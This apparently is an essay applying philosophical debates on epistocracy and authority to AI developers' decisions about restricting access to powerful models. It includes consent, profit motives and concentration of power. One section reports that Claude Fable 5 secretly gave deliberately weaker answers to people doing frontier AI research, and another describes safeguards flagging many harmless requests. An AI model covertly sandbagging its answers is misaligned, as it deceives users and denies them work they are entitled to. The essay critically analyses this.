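A law that set when developers must stop would take part of the decision away from them. They could object that legislators understand the models much less well than they do. Even if that is true, and one developer is also the best judge of how much harm to accept, it isn't obvious that this developer has a right to decide for everyone else. Philosophers discuss the general question under the name epistocracy, a system that gives political power, or more of it, to those who know more.

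### The argument in three steps

Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, sets out the case for epistocracy roughly as follows:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whatever the voters think of them.
2. A few people know better than the rest which decisions those are.
3. If some people know better, they should have authority over the rest.

Anyone who accepts all three claims must accept that the few should rule. Defenders of democracy have often denied that some decisions are better than others, or that anyone knows better which ones are, but both denials are hard to defend. If no political decision were better than any other, there would be nothing wrong with banning dissent. And Viehoff (2016) points out in *Authority and Expertise* that if nobody knew better than anyone else, it would be hard to explain why people criticise politicians or choose carefully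 between candidates.

The first two claims are plausible for AI. Giving a particular hospital a model that finds software flaws either will or won't do more good than harm, and people who have tested the model are more likely to know which.

Aristotle accepted that some people are wiser than others but doubted that the wiser ones would decide best alone. The best student in a class would probably do worse on a hard exam than the top five working together, even though the other four lower the group's average. Similarly, the best judge of a hospital's application may be a group that includes the developer's testers and the hospital's own security staff. But this doesn't show that the hospital should have a vote. As Estlund observes in *Why Not Epistocracy?*, the wise could listen to everyone and then decide by themselves.

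### "What makes you boss?"

David Estlund, the philosopher who introduced the word "epistocracy", grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this gives them authority. He calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If knowing better gave people the right to rule, and Catholic doctrine were true, Catholics would have the right to rule everyone else. A powerful enough church wouldn't need to persuade anyone, because it could decide for itself that it was correct. Estlund thinks the inference is no better when the experts are economists.

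Caplan replied in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people around too. He argued that a panel of economists that stops voters from imposing a tariff mainly prevents the majority from bossing consumers. He added that if it is arrogant to boss people around because you know better, it is even more arrogant to do so when you don't. A developer could similarly argue that refusing a suspected criminal protects his victims rather than ruling over him.

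In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund accepted that majorities boss people and that some bosses are legitimate. He meant his question seriously and thought it could sometimes be answered satisfactorily, but not just by saying that the boss is right.

Estlund's own answer begins with a requirement of general acceptability. Nobody has authority over others without a justification that everyone with a qualified point of view could accept. Mistaken views can qualify, but crazy or vicious ones do not. A Nazi's objection to racial equality therefore carries no weight, while an atheist's objection to rule by the pope does, even if the pope really knows God's will. Estlund does not give a complete test for which views qualify. The requirement is weaker than asking for each person's consent, because an arrangement can be acceptable to people who never agreed to it.

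Knowledge still matters on this view, but it has to come through a procedure that people can accept. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, compares democracy to trial by jury. Juries sometimes convict innocent people, but a jailer who disagrees with a verdict may not release the prisoner. The verdict binds him because trials tend to find the truth and people with very different beliefs can see that they do. Tossing a coin would be equally fair, but nobody would have much reason to respect the result. Similarly, a neighbour who knows that an acquitted man is guilty may not imprison him.

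### Hidden bias among experts

In the nineteenth century, the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed giving better-educated people extra votes. This is a mild form of epistocracy, since nearly everyone would have at least one vote. Estlund considers it the hardest form to reject, because he agrees that education helps people make better political decisions. But he objects that educated people may share another trait that does more harm than their education does good. For example, if racists were more likely than others to seek an education, and remained racist afterwards, giving educated people extra votes could lead to worse decisions.

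Mill's defenders could correct for this by giving the extra votes only to a sample of graduates that matches the population by race, class and gender. Estlund imagines a doubter who then asks about religion, then about prejudices that no survey could detect, and finally about some harmful trait that graduates may share but nobody has thought of. Estlund argues that a reasonable person could suspect such a trait, given the history of groups that have held power over others, and that this suspicion is enough to defeat the case for extra votes. He doesn't claim that the trait exists. Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe this worry, together with disagreement about who the experts are, as the standard reasons why democratic theorists reject epistocracy.

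AI companies draw their staff from an unusual group too. Jeffrey's *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion* cites figures showing that white men held 51% of American science and engineering jobs in 2013, and black women held 2%. A company that hired more widely would still employ mostly people willing to build frontier models, because people who think nobody should build them rarely apply. Its staff may therefore share assumptions about the risks and benefits of AI even if they are diverse in race and gender.

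### Does the suspicion prove too much?

Suspecting a group of hidden biases does not help anyone choose between groups if the same suspicion applies to all of them. Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, proposes that an objection to epistocracy fails if it would also rule out democracy. Ordinary voters may also have hidden biases, and researchers have found some. Mulligan cites Caplan's finding that American voters underestimate the economic benefits of dealing with foreigners, and several studies which found that racism lost Barack Obama a significant number of votes in 2008.

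Lippert-Rasmussen similarly argues that, because votes must be either equal or unequal, it is inconsistent to reject unequal votes for a possible bias that equal votes might also bring. He adds that more educated people could be less prejudiced, which would make Mill's proposal stronger than it first appeared.

Estlund replies that equal voting needs less justification because it doesn't place some people permanently under the rule of others. A voter who loses one election may be in the majority at the next. Mulligan answers that the natural default is no government at all, and that citizens of democracies also live under officials they have little control over. Estlund's reply works better against AI developers than against Mill, because a hospital that a developer turns away will never get to run the developer, whereas under Mill's system it would at least have had some votes.

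Mulligan also argues that a reasonable objection needs some evidence, even if the evidence isn't decisive. This seems right for AI. A vague suspicion about a developer's staff would apply equally to a regulator's staff, who may have studied at the same universities. Evidence that a developer earns money from its own access decisions would support a stronger objection, because regulators usually don't earn money from theirs.

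### Keeping power from the incompetent

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Jason Brennan (2011) argues that incompetent people should not be bosses, and he thinks the case for epistocracy doesn't also need the claim that experts should be. He imagines three juries that each find a defendant guilty. One paid no attention to the trial, another relied on bizarre conspiracy theories, and the last convicted the defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that the defendant would have no duty to accept any of these verdicts and that a government would act unjustly by enforcing them.

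Brennan generalises from these cases to a competence principle, under which it is unjust to use force to take away someone's life, liberty or property, or to change their prospects significantly, as a result of an incompetent or morally unreasonable decision. This holds even if the decision turns out to be correct. A doctor who let a witch doctor choose a prescription by reading alphabet soup would wrong the patient even if the letters happened to spell the right drug.

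He applies the principle to voters, since each vote is a small share of power over other people, and suggests an exam to exclude those who know very little. He accepts Estlund's requirement of general acceptability and admits that an exam may violate it, because reasonable people would disagree about the questions and the pass mark. But he thinks universal voting is even more unjust.

Developers can use this argument against a legislature that regulates models it doesn't understand. But the argument gives developers no authority, because it doesn't settle who should have power once the incompetent have lost it. It also applies to developers' own decisions. Brennan applies his principle to each decision separately, so a jury that has decided many other cases well still may not convict one defendant carelessly. Likewise, if a developer rejected a hospital because an employee had confused it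 with another applicant, handling 200 other applications properly would not excuse the mistake. Refusing a customer differs from convicting a defendant in that the developer does not use force. However, Brennan bases his principle partly on the wrong of exposing people to undue risk, and a careless refusal can also do that.

### Limited power for expert institutions

Even competent, unbiased experts may achieve less than other people would, because they need cooperation. Lippert-Rasmussen bases his objection to epistocracy on this point. Suppose the experts' best plan for fighting an epidemic would save 1,000 lives if everyone followed it, but saves only 600 because many people resent having had no say and ignore it. If a slightly worse plan that people helped to choose would save 800, the experts shouldn't rule even though they know best. The example fits Anthropic's search for flaws in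 open-source software fairly well, because the repairs depend on volunteers, some of whom have already asked the company to slow down.

Anne Jeffrey defends a narrower form of expert rule, in which institutions with specialised knowledge make binding decisions, but only within their field. The field should not be mainly political, which avoids the argument about who is politically wise. Epidemiologists, for instance, already judge one another by standards that most other people accept. She suggests combining the American weather service with FEMA, the federal disaster agency, so that FEMA's emergency powers would start as soon as the forecasters declared an emergency, without waiting for a president or governor. She also wants directors to earn the post through qualifications assessed by other experts in their field, instead of being appointed by the president.

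These institutions would be close to guardians within their field, since Jeffrey does not want their authority to depend on elected officials. She recognises a danger in this. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, Liberia's health officials issued rules that conflicted with some people's religious beliefs and burial customs. Objectors couldn't show that the officials were wrong about the disease, so the officials treated their objections as unreasonable. Many people refused to comply, and Ebola continued to spread.

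Jeffrey proposes that an expert institution should settle the facts but leave people a choice about what to do. It has to offer options that people with different values can accept. A choice between leaving home and paying a large fine would not be enough, because those who most wanted to stay might be unable to pay.

A developer could adapt this rule for applicants it turns away. A hospital whose logins are too weak for direct access could choose to improve them, let a vetted security firm examine its software, or use a product that only returns repairs. The hospital would then know what it could do next, and a hospital with little money would still have an option.

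Developers don't meet all of Jeffrey's conditions, though. She expects expert institutions to be free of outside interests such as lobbying, while a developer has investors and customers. And a developer's expertise covers what a model can do but not whether a children's hospital should come before a power station.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives knowledge a larger role. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the "service conception", is that authority is justified when it helps the people under it. More exactly, a person has authority over others to the extent that they would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying that person's instructions than by relying on their own judgement.

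Viehoff gives the example of a passenger who has a heart attack on a plane. A doctor on board can't perform the treatment himself but tells you what to do. You already have a reason to save the sick passenger, and you are more likely to succeed if you follow the doctor's orders, so you should do what he says because he says it. His instructions replace your own judgement about how hard to press on the chest, rather than being one more opinion to consider.

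On the plane, knowing better seems to give someone the right to decide, at least for a few minutes. Whether this extends to governments is disputed. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test is inadequate for political authority.

Viehoff thinks that even if authority is a service, experts can rarely provide it in politics. Following advice helps only if you can recognise experts reliably enough to do better than you would alone. Suppose a hospital manager makes the right decision about security 60% of the time, while a real expert would be right 90% of the time and a fraud 20%. If the manager picks a real expert only half the time, following the advice gives the right decision in 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55% of cases, which is worse than deciding alone. The advice would help only if the manager picked a real expert more than about 57% of the time.

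Moral experts are much harder to recognise than some other kinds of expert. A person who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits, and a patient can compare how often two doctors' treatments work. But the only way to check a moral judgement is to use your own, which is what you wanted help with. People with different moral views will also recognise different experts. Someone who mostly fears misuse might choose Anthropic's Dario Amodei, while someone who mostly values the freedom to use AI might choose OpenAI's Sam Altman. Neither man would then have authority over both people, let alone over a whole country.

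People might do better by following an expert without knowing why they should, as a young child obeys a parent. Viehoff doubts that this would last in politics. If the public trusted whichever company called itself safety-minded, other companies would want the same label, and people who couldn't judge safety would not notice when the label was no longer reliable.

His argument applies to the claim that people must obey someone because that person is an expert. It still allows voters or institutions to prefer experts when they fill a post whose authority comes from somewhere else. For example, a government could appoint a former Anthropic tester to run a safety agency, and the tester's authority would come from the post.

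### One refusal, several verdicts

Suppose that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it refused to give the hospital network with weak logins access to the model, and that its technical judgement was correct. The network could not get a comparable model elsewhere, so the refusal was an exercise of public power. None of these philosophers wrote about Mythos Preview, but their views suggest different answers to whether knowing better would be enough to give Anthropic the right to decide.

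| View | Could Anthropic hold the model back at first? | Could it choose which defenders to admit first? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple epistocracy | Yes | Yes, if it also judges the moral questions best |
| Estlund | Not just because it knows better | No, it would need a procedure that reasonable people could accept |
| Brennan | Competence is necessary but gives it no right | The same, and a careless decision about even one applicant would be unjust |
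| Lippert-Rasmussen | Yes, unless sharing the decision would work better | Less likely, because repairs depend on other people's cooperation |
| Mulligan | Possibly, since a vague suspicion of bias is no objection | Possibly, unless there is evidence of bias |
| Jeffrey | Only if it were as independent as a scientific agency | No, because this goes beyond technical expertise |
| Raz | Yes, over people who would act better by following it | Only over those same people |
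| Viehoff | Perhaps, where outsiders can check its technical claims | No, because people would choose different moral experts |

The clearest disagreement about the first few weeks is between Raz and Estlund. The hospital network already has reasons to protect its own patients and to avoid helping criminals attack other hospitals. Raz's test is met if accepting the refusal would help the network act on those reasons. For Estlund, this isn't enough if the network can reasonably doubt Anthropic's judgement. Outside tests, such as those by the UK's AI Security Institute, made it less reasonable to doubt that the model was dangerous. They couldn't show whether Anthropic or a health ministry should decide which hospitals came first, and on most of the views, knowledge alone doesn't give anyone the right to make that decision.

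It would be wrong for the network's staff to use a login borrowed from one of Anthropic's partners, because the servers belong to someone else. This would be just as wrong if the model were mediocre and Anthropic had no special knowledge of it. Anthropic needs that knowledge to justify leaving the network's patients exposed, which is harder than explaining why the network should stay out.

### Who has consented?

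Doctors know more about medicine than their patients, but as Estlund notes, their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. A developer would have difficulty basing its own right to decide on consent, because most of the groups its decisions affect have not consented.

The case for consent is strongest for customers who accept a developer's terms. Someone who signs up for Fable 5.2, for example, agrees that Anthropic may keep their data for 30 days to look for misuse. This consent is weaker if there is no other supplier, or if the customer is a hospital whose patients never saw the terms. It also covers only how the company treats that customer. People cannot consent to something without intending to, and someone who accepts the terms to get help with a spreadsheet does not intend to let Anthropic decide which hospitals may defend themselves.

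Applying for access may count as accepting the developer's procedure, but it is weak evidence of free agreement when the applicant can't get a similar model elsewhere. A novelist who enters a competition can't complain that nobody asked her permission before giving the prize to someone else, but she can publish her novel without the prize. The applicant has to accept the developer's procedure or go without the model. In April most organisations couldn't formally apply for Mythos Preview, so they hadn't accepted the procedure even by applying.

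Third parties have not consented to anything, and either decision about a hospital with weak logins could harm them. The same person could be a patient there and a customer of a bank that criminals attack with a stolen login.

The developer has no permission to keep people out, but it also lacks consent to impose the risks of releasing the model to everyone. Even if millions of customers accept the terms, one of them might use the model to shut down a hospital whose patients agreed to nothing. Publishing the model's weights is worse in this respect, because people who later decide that the risk is too high cannot withdraw the weights. A lack of consent therefore counts against both restriction and release, and does not by itself favour either.

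If a developer needed everyone's consent, it could do nothing, and even doing nothing would leave some people without protection. Other risky activities have the same problem. Drivers, for example, don't ask every pedestrian for permission. Driving is acceptable partly because drivers need a licence and insurance, under rules that pedestrians can vote to change. AI developers could work under similar rules, but public institutions would have to make those rules.

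Estlund suggests another way authority can exist without actual consent. If it would be morally wrong to refuse consent, he argues, authority can exist just as if people had consented. He calls this "normative consent". For example, if some members of a society without courts set up a good jury system, it would be wrong for the others to reject its authority. He applies the idea only to authority, not to invasive acts. Even if it is wrong for someone to refuse to give blood, a doctor may not take it by force.

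Normative consent might cover a short emergency restriction. If Anthropic had asked the hospital network to wait a few weeks while software makers repaired the worst flaws, and had explained why, refusing might have been unreasonable. The case is much weaker for an indefinite restriction under criteria that Anthropic had not explained. In Estlund's example, people ought to accept the jury system because everyone can see its quality, but the network could not assess the quality of unpublished criteria.

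### What polls can and can't settle

Developers can't ask everyone for consent, but pollsters can ask a sample of people what they want. The American polls Austin cited suggest that most people want AI to develop more slowly. But the question about a pause covered both AI development and data-centre construction, so some people may have supported the pause mainly because they didn't want a data centre near their home.

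In the same polls, majorities supported federal regulation and independent safety standards, so most Americans seem unwilling to leave safety entirely to the companies. But a person can want independent standards and still be content for a company to choose its customers within them. None of these questions was about whether a developer, a legislature or a scientific agency should decide who gets a model that can break into computers.

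Majority support for each part of a policy doesn't guarantee majority support for the whole. If 63% of a group want a pause and 57% want federal regulation, the share who want both could be anywhere from 20% to 57%. The wording of a question can also affect the answers. In the epidemic example, people's choices changed when the description counted deaths instead of lives saved. Similarly, people might answer a question about keeping a dangerous model from criminals differently from one about keeping a security tool from hospitals.

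Even a perfect poll would not be consent. If most patients on a ward agreed to try a new drug, the doctors still couldn't give it to the others. Patients who agreed could also change their minds and stop the treatment, while answering a poll gives people no power over what happens next. An election doesn't obtain everyone's consent either, but voters can later remove the people it puts in office.

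Polls are still useful evidence about which arrangements people could accept. If most people support independent standards, a developer can't easily claim that only cranks object to it deciding alone. Low support would be weaker evidence against the objection, because on Estlund's view an objection can be reasonable even if few people share it. A developer that relied on polls would also have to follow them when they were inconvenient. It could not cite public caution as its reason for refusing a hospital access while ignoring the majority who wanted a pause in development.

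## Can a developer be trusted when restricting access also pays?

A developer that cites public opinion only when it is convenient may be following its own interests. Dahl's third requirement for guardians, the virtue to put the public good first, would rule this out. Holding back a dangerous model can be profitable even though it means turning customers away, so outsiders can't assume that a company that does so is making a sacrifice or meets this requirement.

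### Acton and Mill on power

Dahl (1998) argues in *On Democracy* that even if a small group knew best how to govern, this would not show that everyone else could safely trust it with power. He quotes Lord Acton's 1887 remark that "power tends to corrupt; absolute power corrupts absolutely", and expects even wise and worthy rulers to abuse their position within a few years or generations.

John Stuart Mill's worry applies even to rulers who are not corrupt. In 1861, when British working people could not vote, he asked whether any member of Parliament ever looked at a question, even for an instant, through a worker's eyes. He did not accuse members of deliberately sacrificing workers' interests. He concluded that people are safe from harm by others only to the extent that they can protect themselves. Dahl treats both men's maxims as prudent rules drawn from experience, not as strict laws.

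Mill's worry fits AI developers better than Acton's. No developer has absolute power, but even executives who aren't greedy could easily overlook a small town's computer staff, because they spend their days with investors and large customers.

Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, rejects Dahl's view that no elite would do what it knew to be right unless the people controlled it. He argues that some people inevitably have more of the virtues that governing requires. That is probably true of individuals, but a company's staff changes, and the company always needs money. Even a corporate structure meant to protect the company's mission doesn't remove the pressure to earn money.

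### What a developer gains and loses

Restricting a model can benefit its developer in several ways:

- The developer can charge more for something scarce. Fable 5 cost customers less than half as much as Mythos Preview, according to The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026).
- Competitors find the model harder to copy. They can train a cheap model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation, but only if they can get the answers.
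- Calling a model too dangerous to release attracts publicity.
- Governments may look kindly on a company that gives them early access or a say in who else gets it.
- The developer's own researchers can use the model to build the next one, while rivals make do with something weaker.

The price difference is weak evidence that Anthropic was exploiting scarcity. The company had offered the Glasswing partners up to $100 million in credits, so some of them may have paid little or nothing.

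Restriction also has commercial costs. Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales of Mythos Preview while OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 to anyone. The safeguards on Fable 5 then made it a worse product. Anthropic's system card, a technical document published with the model, gives scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical programming tasks. Mythos 5 scored 88%. Fable 5 scored lower, at 84.3%, because the safeguards interrupted about a fifth of its attempts and a weaker model took over. GPT-5.5 scored about 83% in the same set-up, so the safeguards removed roughly three-quarters of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on that test.

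The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimated that about 5% of ordinary requests triggered the safeguards, including a "sometimes comically" broad range of questions about biology. He still thought the model was worth having, because the realistic alternative was using the weaker model for every request.

A developer can also lose business by refusing a government. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which limited defence contractors' use of its products (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The refusal suggests that Anthropic was not only seeking the government's favour.

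### Why a mixed motive matters

A mechanic who says your brakes are worn will earn money from replacing them. The brakes may still be worn, and if they are, you should replace them whatever the mechanic's motive. But the mechanic's word is weaker evidence than a friend's, so you might ask to see the brake pads.

A developer's warning is weaker evidence of danger when the developer profits from restricting access. Suppose half of all new models are too dangerous for general release. A developer with nothing to gain flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 models, it gives 45 correct warnings and 5 false ones, so a warning is right 90% of the time. Now suppose restriction is profitable, and the developer flags 60% of the harmless models instead of 10%. It gives 45 correct warnings and 30 false ones, so a warning is right only 60% of the time. A warning still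 raises the probability of danger from 50% to 60%, but outsiders have much more reason to want their own tests.

Reassurances deserve the same skepticism, because selling a model is profitable too. Anthropic released Fable 5 only about a week after writing that it lacked safeguards robust enough for such a release. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had also just filed to sell its shares to the public. The timing doesn't show that the filing influenced the release, but having a product on sale does appeal to investors.

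In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Sam Altman accused it of "fear-based marketing". Altman runs OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, so he had a commercial reason to persuade customers that Anthropic was exaggerating. OpenAI had also held back GPT-2 because of the harm it might do, and a few weeks after Altman's remark it limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by September both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion.

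Altman and Anthropic both have an interest in this dispute, but that doesn't make either of them wrong. The results from the UK's AI Security Institute and Mozilla are better evidence than either company's word, and they largely support Anthropic. Altman could still be right that Anthropic benefited from frightening people, since an accurate warning can also be very good advertising.

### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

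Anthropic's motives were hardest to trust when it limited help with AI research. It released Fable 5 on June 9 with a 319-page system card. One paragraph disclosed that the model would give weaker help to people who seemed to be developing frontier language models, without telling them. The limit covered work such as preparing the first stage of a model's training, connecting many computers to train one model, and designing AI chips. Willison (2026) copied the paragraph the next day, before Anthropic rewrote it.

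Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but less usefully than it could, whereas it passed requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model and told the user. Anthropic expected the less useful answers to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The company's main reason was safety, because it did not want to help other developers build models as dangerous as its own without equally good safeguards. It said in the revised system card that it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but it thought a technical limit would work better against the people most willing to break that rule. It later told Fortune that it also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to catch up in AI chips with the United States and its allies.

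Anthropic had a separate reason for hiding the limit, which was to launch sooner with a narrower safeguard. A visible safeguard would need to be more robust, so it would take longer to build, and it would catch more harmless requests.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was "appalling" to lose access, in an underhand way, to the best models for his work. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, complained that people developing AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research would get worse help. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs", as Goldman reports.

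On June 10, the day after the release, Anthropic said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It kept the limit, but said flagged requests would now go visibly to Claude Opus 4.8 and customers using the model in their own programs would receive a reason for each refusal. It warned that the visible safeguards would flag harmless requests more often while it worked to improve the safeguards.

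### Secrecy, self-interest and the limit itself

The secrecy was the easiest part to criticise. A customer who knows about a refusal can complain or buy from someone else, but one who unknowingly gets a deliberately poor answer may waste weeks on it and can't object. Anthropic had disclosed the general policy in a system card, but most customers never read those.

Mowshowitz adds that the 0.03% of traffic targeted by the policy understated its potential harm, because people might suspect sabotage whenever Fable 5 gave an odd answer about machine learning. He thought a visible limit on ten times as many requests would have been less disruptive. Anthropic resolved this complaint by making the limit visible within two days, and Mowshowitz praised the company for doing so. He reports that Ball also thought Anthropic had quickly done the right thing.

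The reversal did not resolve the complaint about self-interest. A rule that stops customers from building rival models protects Anthropic's business whether or not it makes anyone safer. Anthropic called the original measures "competitive use safeguards" in one heading of the system card. The heading is weak evidence of motive, but it shows that the company was aware the measures affected competition.

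Mowshowitz thinks it is legitimate to have both commercial and safety reasons for the limit. A company doesn't normally have to help its competitors. A carmaker, for example, can refuse to lend its engineers to a rival without wronging anyone. He is right that the commercial reason could justify the limit by itself. But if that were the justification, Anthropic would be acting as an ordinary business rather than a guardian, and would have no special claim to the public's trust.

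If the limit is meant for safety, it should depend on how careful the other developer is. Anthropic said it worried about developers without adequate safeguards, but it describes the limit in terms of the kind of work a customer is doing and mentions no exception for careful developers. A careful university laboratory and a reckless start-up that asked for the same help would therefore get the same weaker model. Anthropic may have no reliable way to check every developer's safeguards, but it does run such checks on people who want help with cybersecurity.

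Some critics objected to the limit even if Anthropic applied it openly. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals altogether. Anthropic answered that the limit does not affect the vast majority of programming and machine-learning work. Its value depends on how much it slows dangerous projects, and Anthropic has published little evidence about that.

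Anthropic's quick reversal also fits Mill's maxim. The researchers it helped had large audiences and could take their work to other companies. The organisations that couldn't get Mythos Preview in April were much less able to protect themselves, and many waited until June.

### Testimony from people who left

Employees can see evidence of a company's motives that outsiders can't. In September and October 2026, two employees of leading developers left and publicly criticised how these companies treat safety.

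Jacob Coxon spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned in early September, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not fully understood what was at stake. In his view, Anthropic's staff had understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of his shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he gave up money to say this. He also criticised OpenAI, in which he still owned shares. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He is therefore a good witness to the pressure inside the company, but he did not report any misconduct.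 According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called both companies' safety work inadequate under that pressure, but not fake.

Some colleagues who stayed supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent AI. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that companies keep building partly because of commercial pressure. These statements are somewhat more credible because they could embarrass the speakers' employer. They are evidence of commercial pressure, but they don't show that Anthropic restricts access for profit.

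Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, while Jan Leike's similar warning when he left OpenAI in 2024 drew about 6 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that the size of the audience doesn't show who was right. People may believe a claim simply because they keep hearing it, and public anger about data centres had already made many people receptive.

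David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years at OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he wrote that the company's "culture is broken" and that its sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and then strengthens the safeguards. Robinson argued that this guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the models become more capable, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports. He wanted standards closer to those of the nuclear industry.

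OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. It had also delayed a model's release over safety concerns, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), so it does not always put launches ahead of safety. Robinson's account is one person's view, and dissatisfied employees are more likely than contented ones to write essays. But employees who stay have a reason to keep quiet, because they have salaries and shares to protect.

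Both men described pressure to build and sell models too quickly, and neither accused his employer of holding models back for profit. If they are right, outsiders should be more sceptical when a developer calls a model safe enough to sell than when it calls one too dangerous to release. This would not apply to every restriction, because a company loses a lot of revenue by withholding a whole product but very little by giving worse answers to a few potential rivals.

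### Signs of a safety motive

Outsiders can check what a developer loses from a restriction, whom it affects and whether anyone else can confirm the danger, though these checks can't prove executives' motives. By these signs, Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview looks more trustworthy than its limit on AI development.

| Sign | Holding back Mythos Preview | Limiting help with frontier AI development |
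|---|---|---|
| Does it cost the developer much? | Yes, nine weeks of general sales | Probably not, since it was expected to affect 0.03% of traffic |
| Can outsiders confirm the danger? | Largely, through tests by the AI Security Institute and Mozilla | Hardly, and Anthropic itself is uncertain how severe it is |
| Does it spare rivals who pose little danger? | Partly: Google got access, though it is also an investor in Anthropic | Apparently not, since the limit depends on the task |
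| Did it end or loosen? | Yes, for most uses, when Fable 5 came out | It became visible, but Anthropic kept it |
| Does it bind the developer too? | No, Anthropic's staff used the model | No, Anthropic's staff use the model |

A developer that exempts itself from its own access restrictions is not always suspect. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview to find flaws in other people's software, but this gave the company no competitive advantage over the attackers it was trying to stop, because it does not compete with them. It does compete with other developers of frontier models. If faster AI development is dangerous, Anthropic's own research adds to the danger, and the company reported extensive internal use of Mythos 5 before the release.

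Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, proposed reversing the rule. The laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. He thought that, by definition, this would stop the frontier from advancing. That doesn't seem to follow, because a rival just behind the leader could use the leader's model to overtake it. But his proposal does address a weakness in Anthropic's rule, under which other developers give up something that Anthropic keeps.

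Outsiders are trying to check whether Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and can therefore be trusted to go faster, so its own assurance would not settle the question. Its record of restraining itself is mixed. In February 2026 it abandoned a safety policy commitment that had applied regardless of what rivals did, according to The Next Web. In November it revealed that it had delayed training, which is a real sacrifice for a company competing with others. It could make its motives easier to judge by publishing how much its own staff use its models for the work it restricts, and by giving the same help to any rival whose safeguards pass an outside inspection.

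## When does guarding access become a concentration of power?

A developer that withholds a model can usually keep using it. If its staff use that model to help build the next one, a restriction that began as a safety measure also gives the company a lead. Power becomes concentrated when a few actors hold a growing share of economic, political or military capability while the checks on them weaken. Restricted access could lead to this in stages, as the developer keeps its best models to itself, builds their successors faster, becomes necessary to businesses and governments, and eventually becomes too important for anyone to regulate or replace. There is good evidence for the early stages but little for the later ones.

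### The gap between private and public models

Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources. In one public result, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest models can be released safely, and people at both companies have debated keeping future ones for internal use only.

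Caution explains only part of the gap. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out that a public release takes a lot of work that internal use does not. The company has to build safeguards and a user interface, deal with lawyers and cloud providers, and train the model in things its own researchers hardly need, such as designing slides. Patel expects the gap to widen, because the same delay in months means a larger difference in ability when progress speeds up, and because a company racing to build superintelligence gains more from getting there first than from selling its current model.

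Patel is forecasting from incentives, but Anthropic also has a strong incentive to keep releasing models, because it could lose revenue if it stopped. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coding and agent work customers buy has brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue.

### Does a private lead grow?

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September 2026 that the model Astra was probably "our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He added that productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI moved some plans forward by six months (Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). He was promoting a product he works on, and he was describing product plans rather than research.

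The next day, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work.

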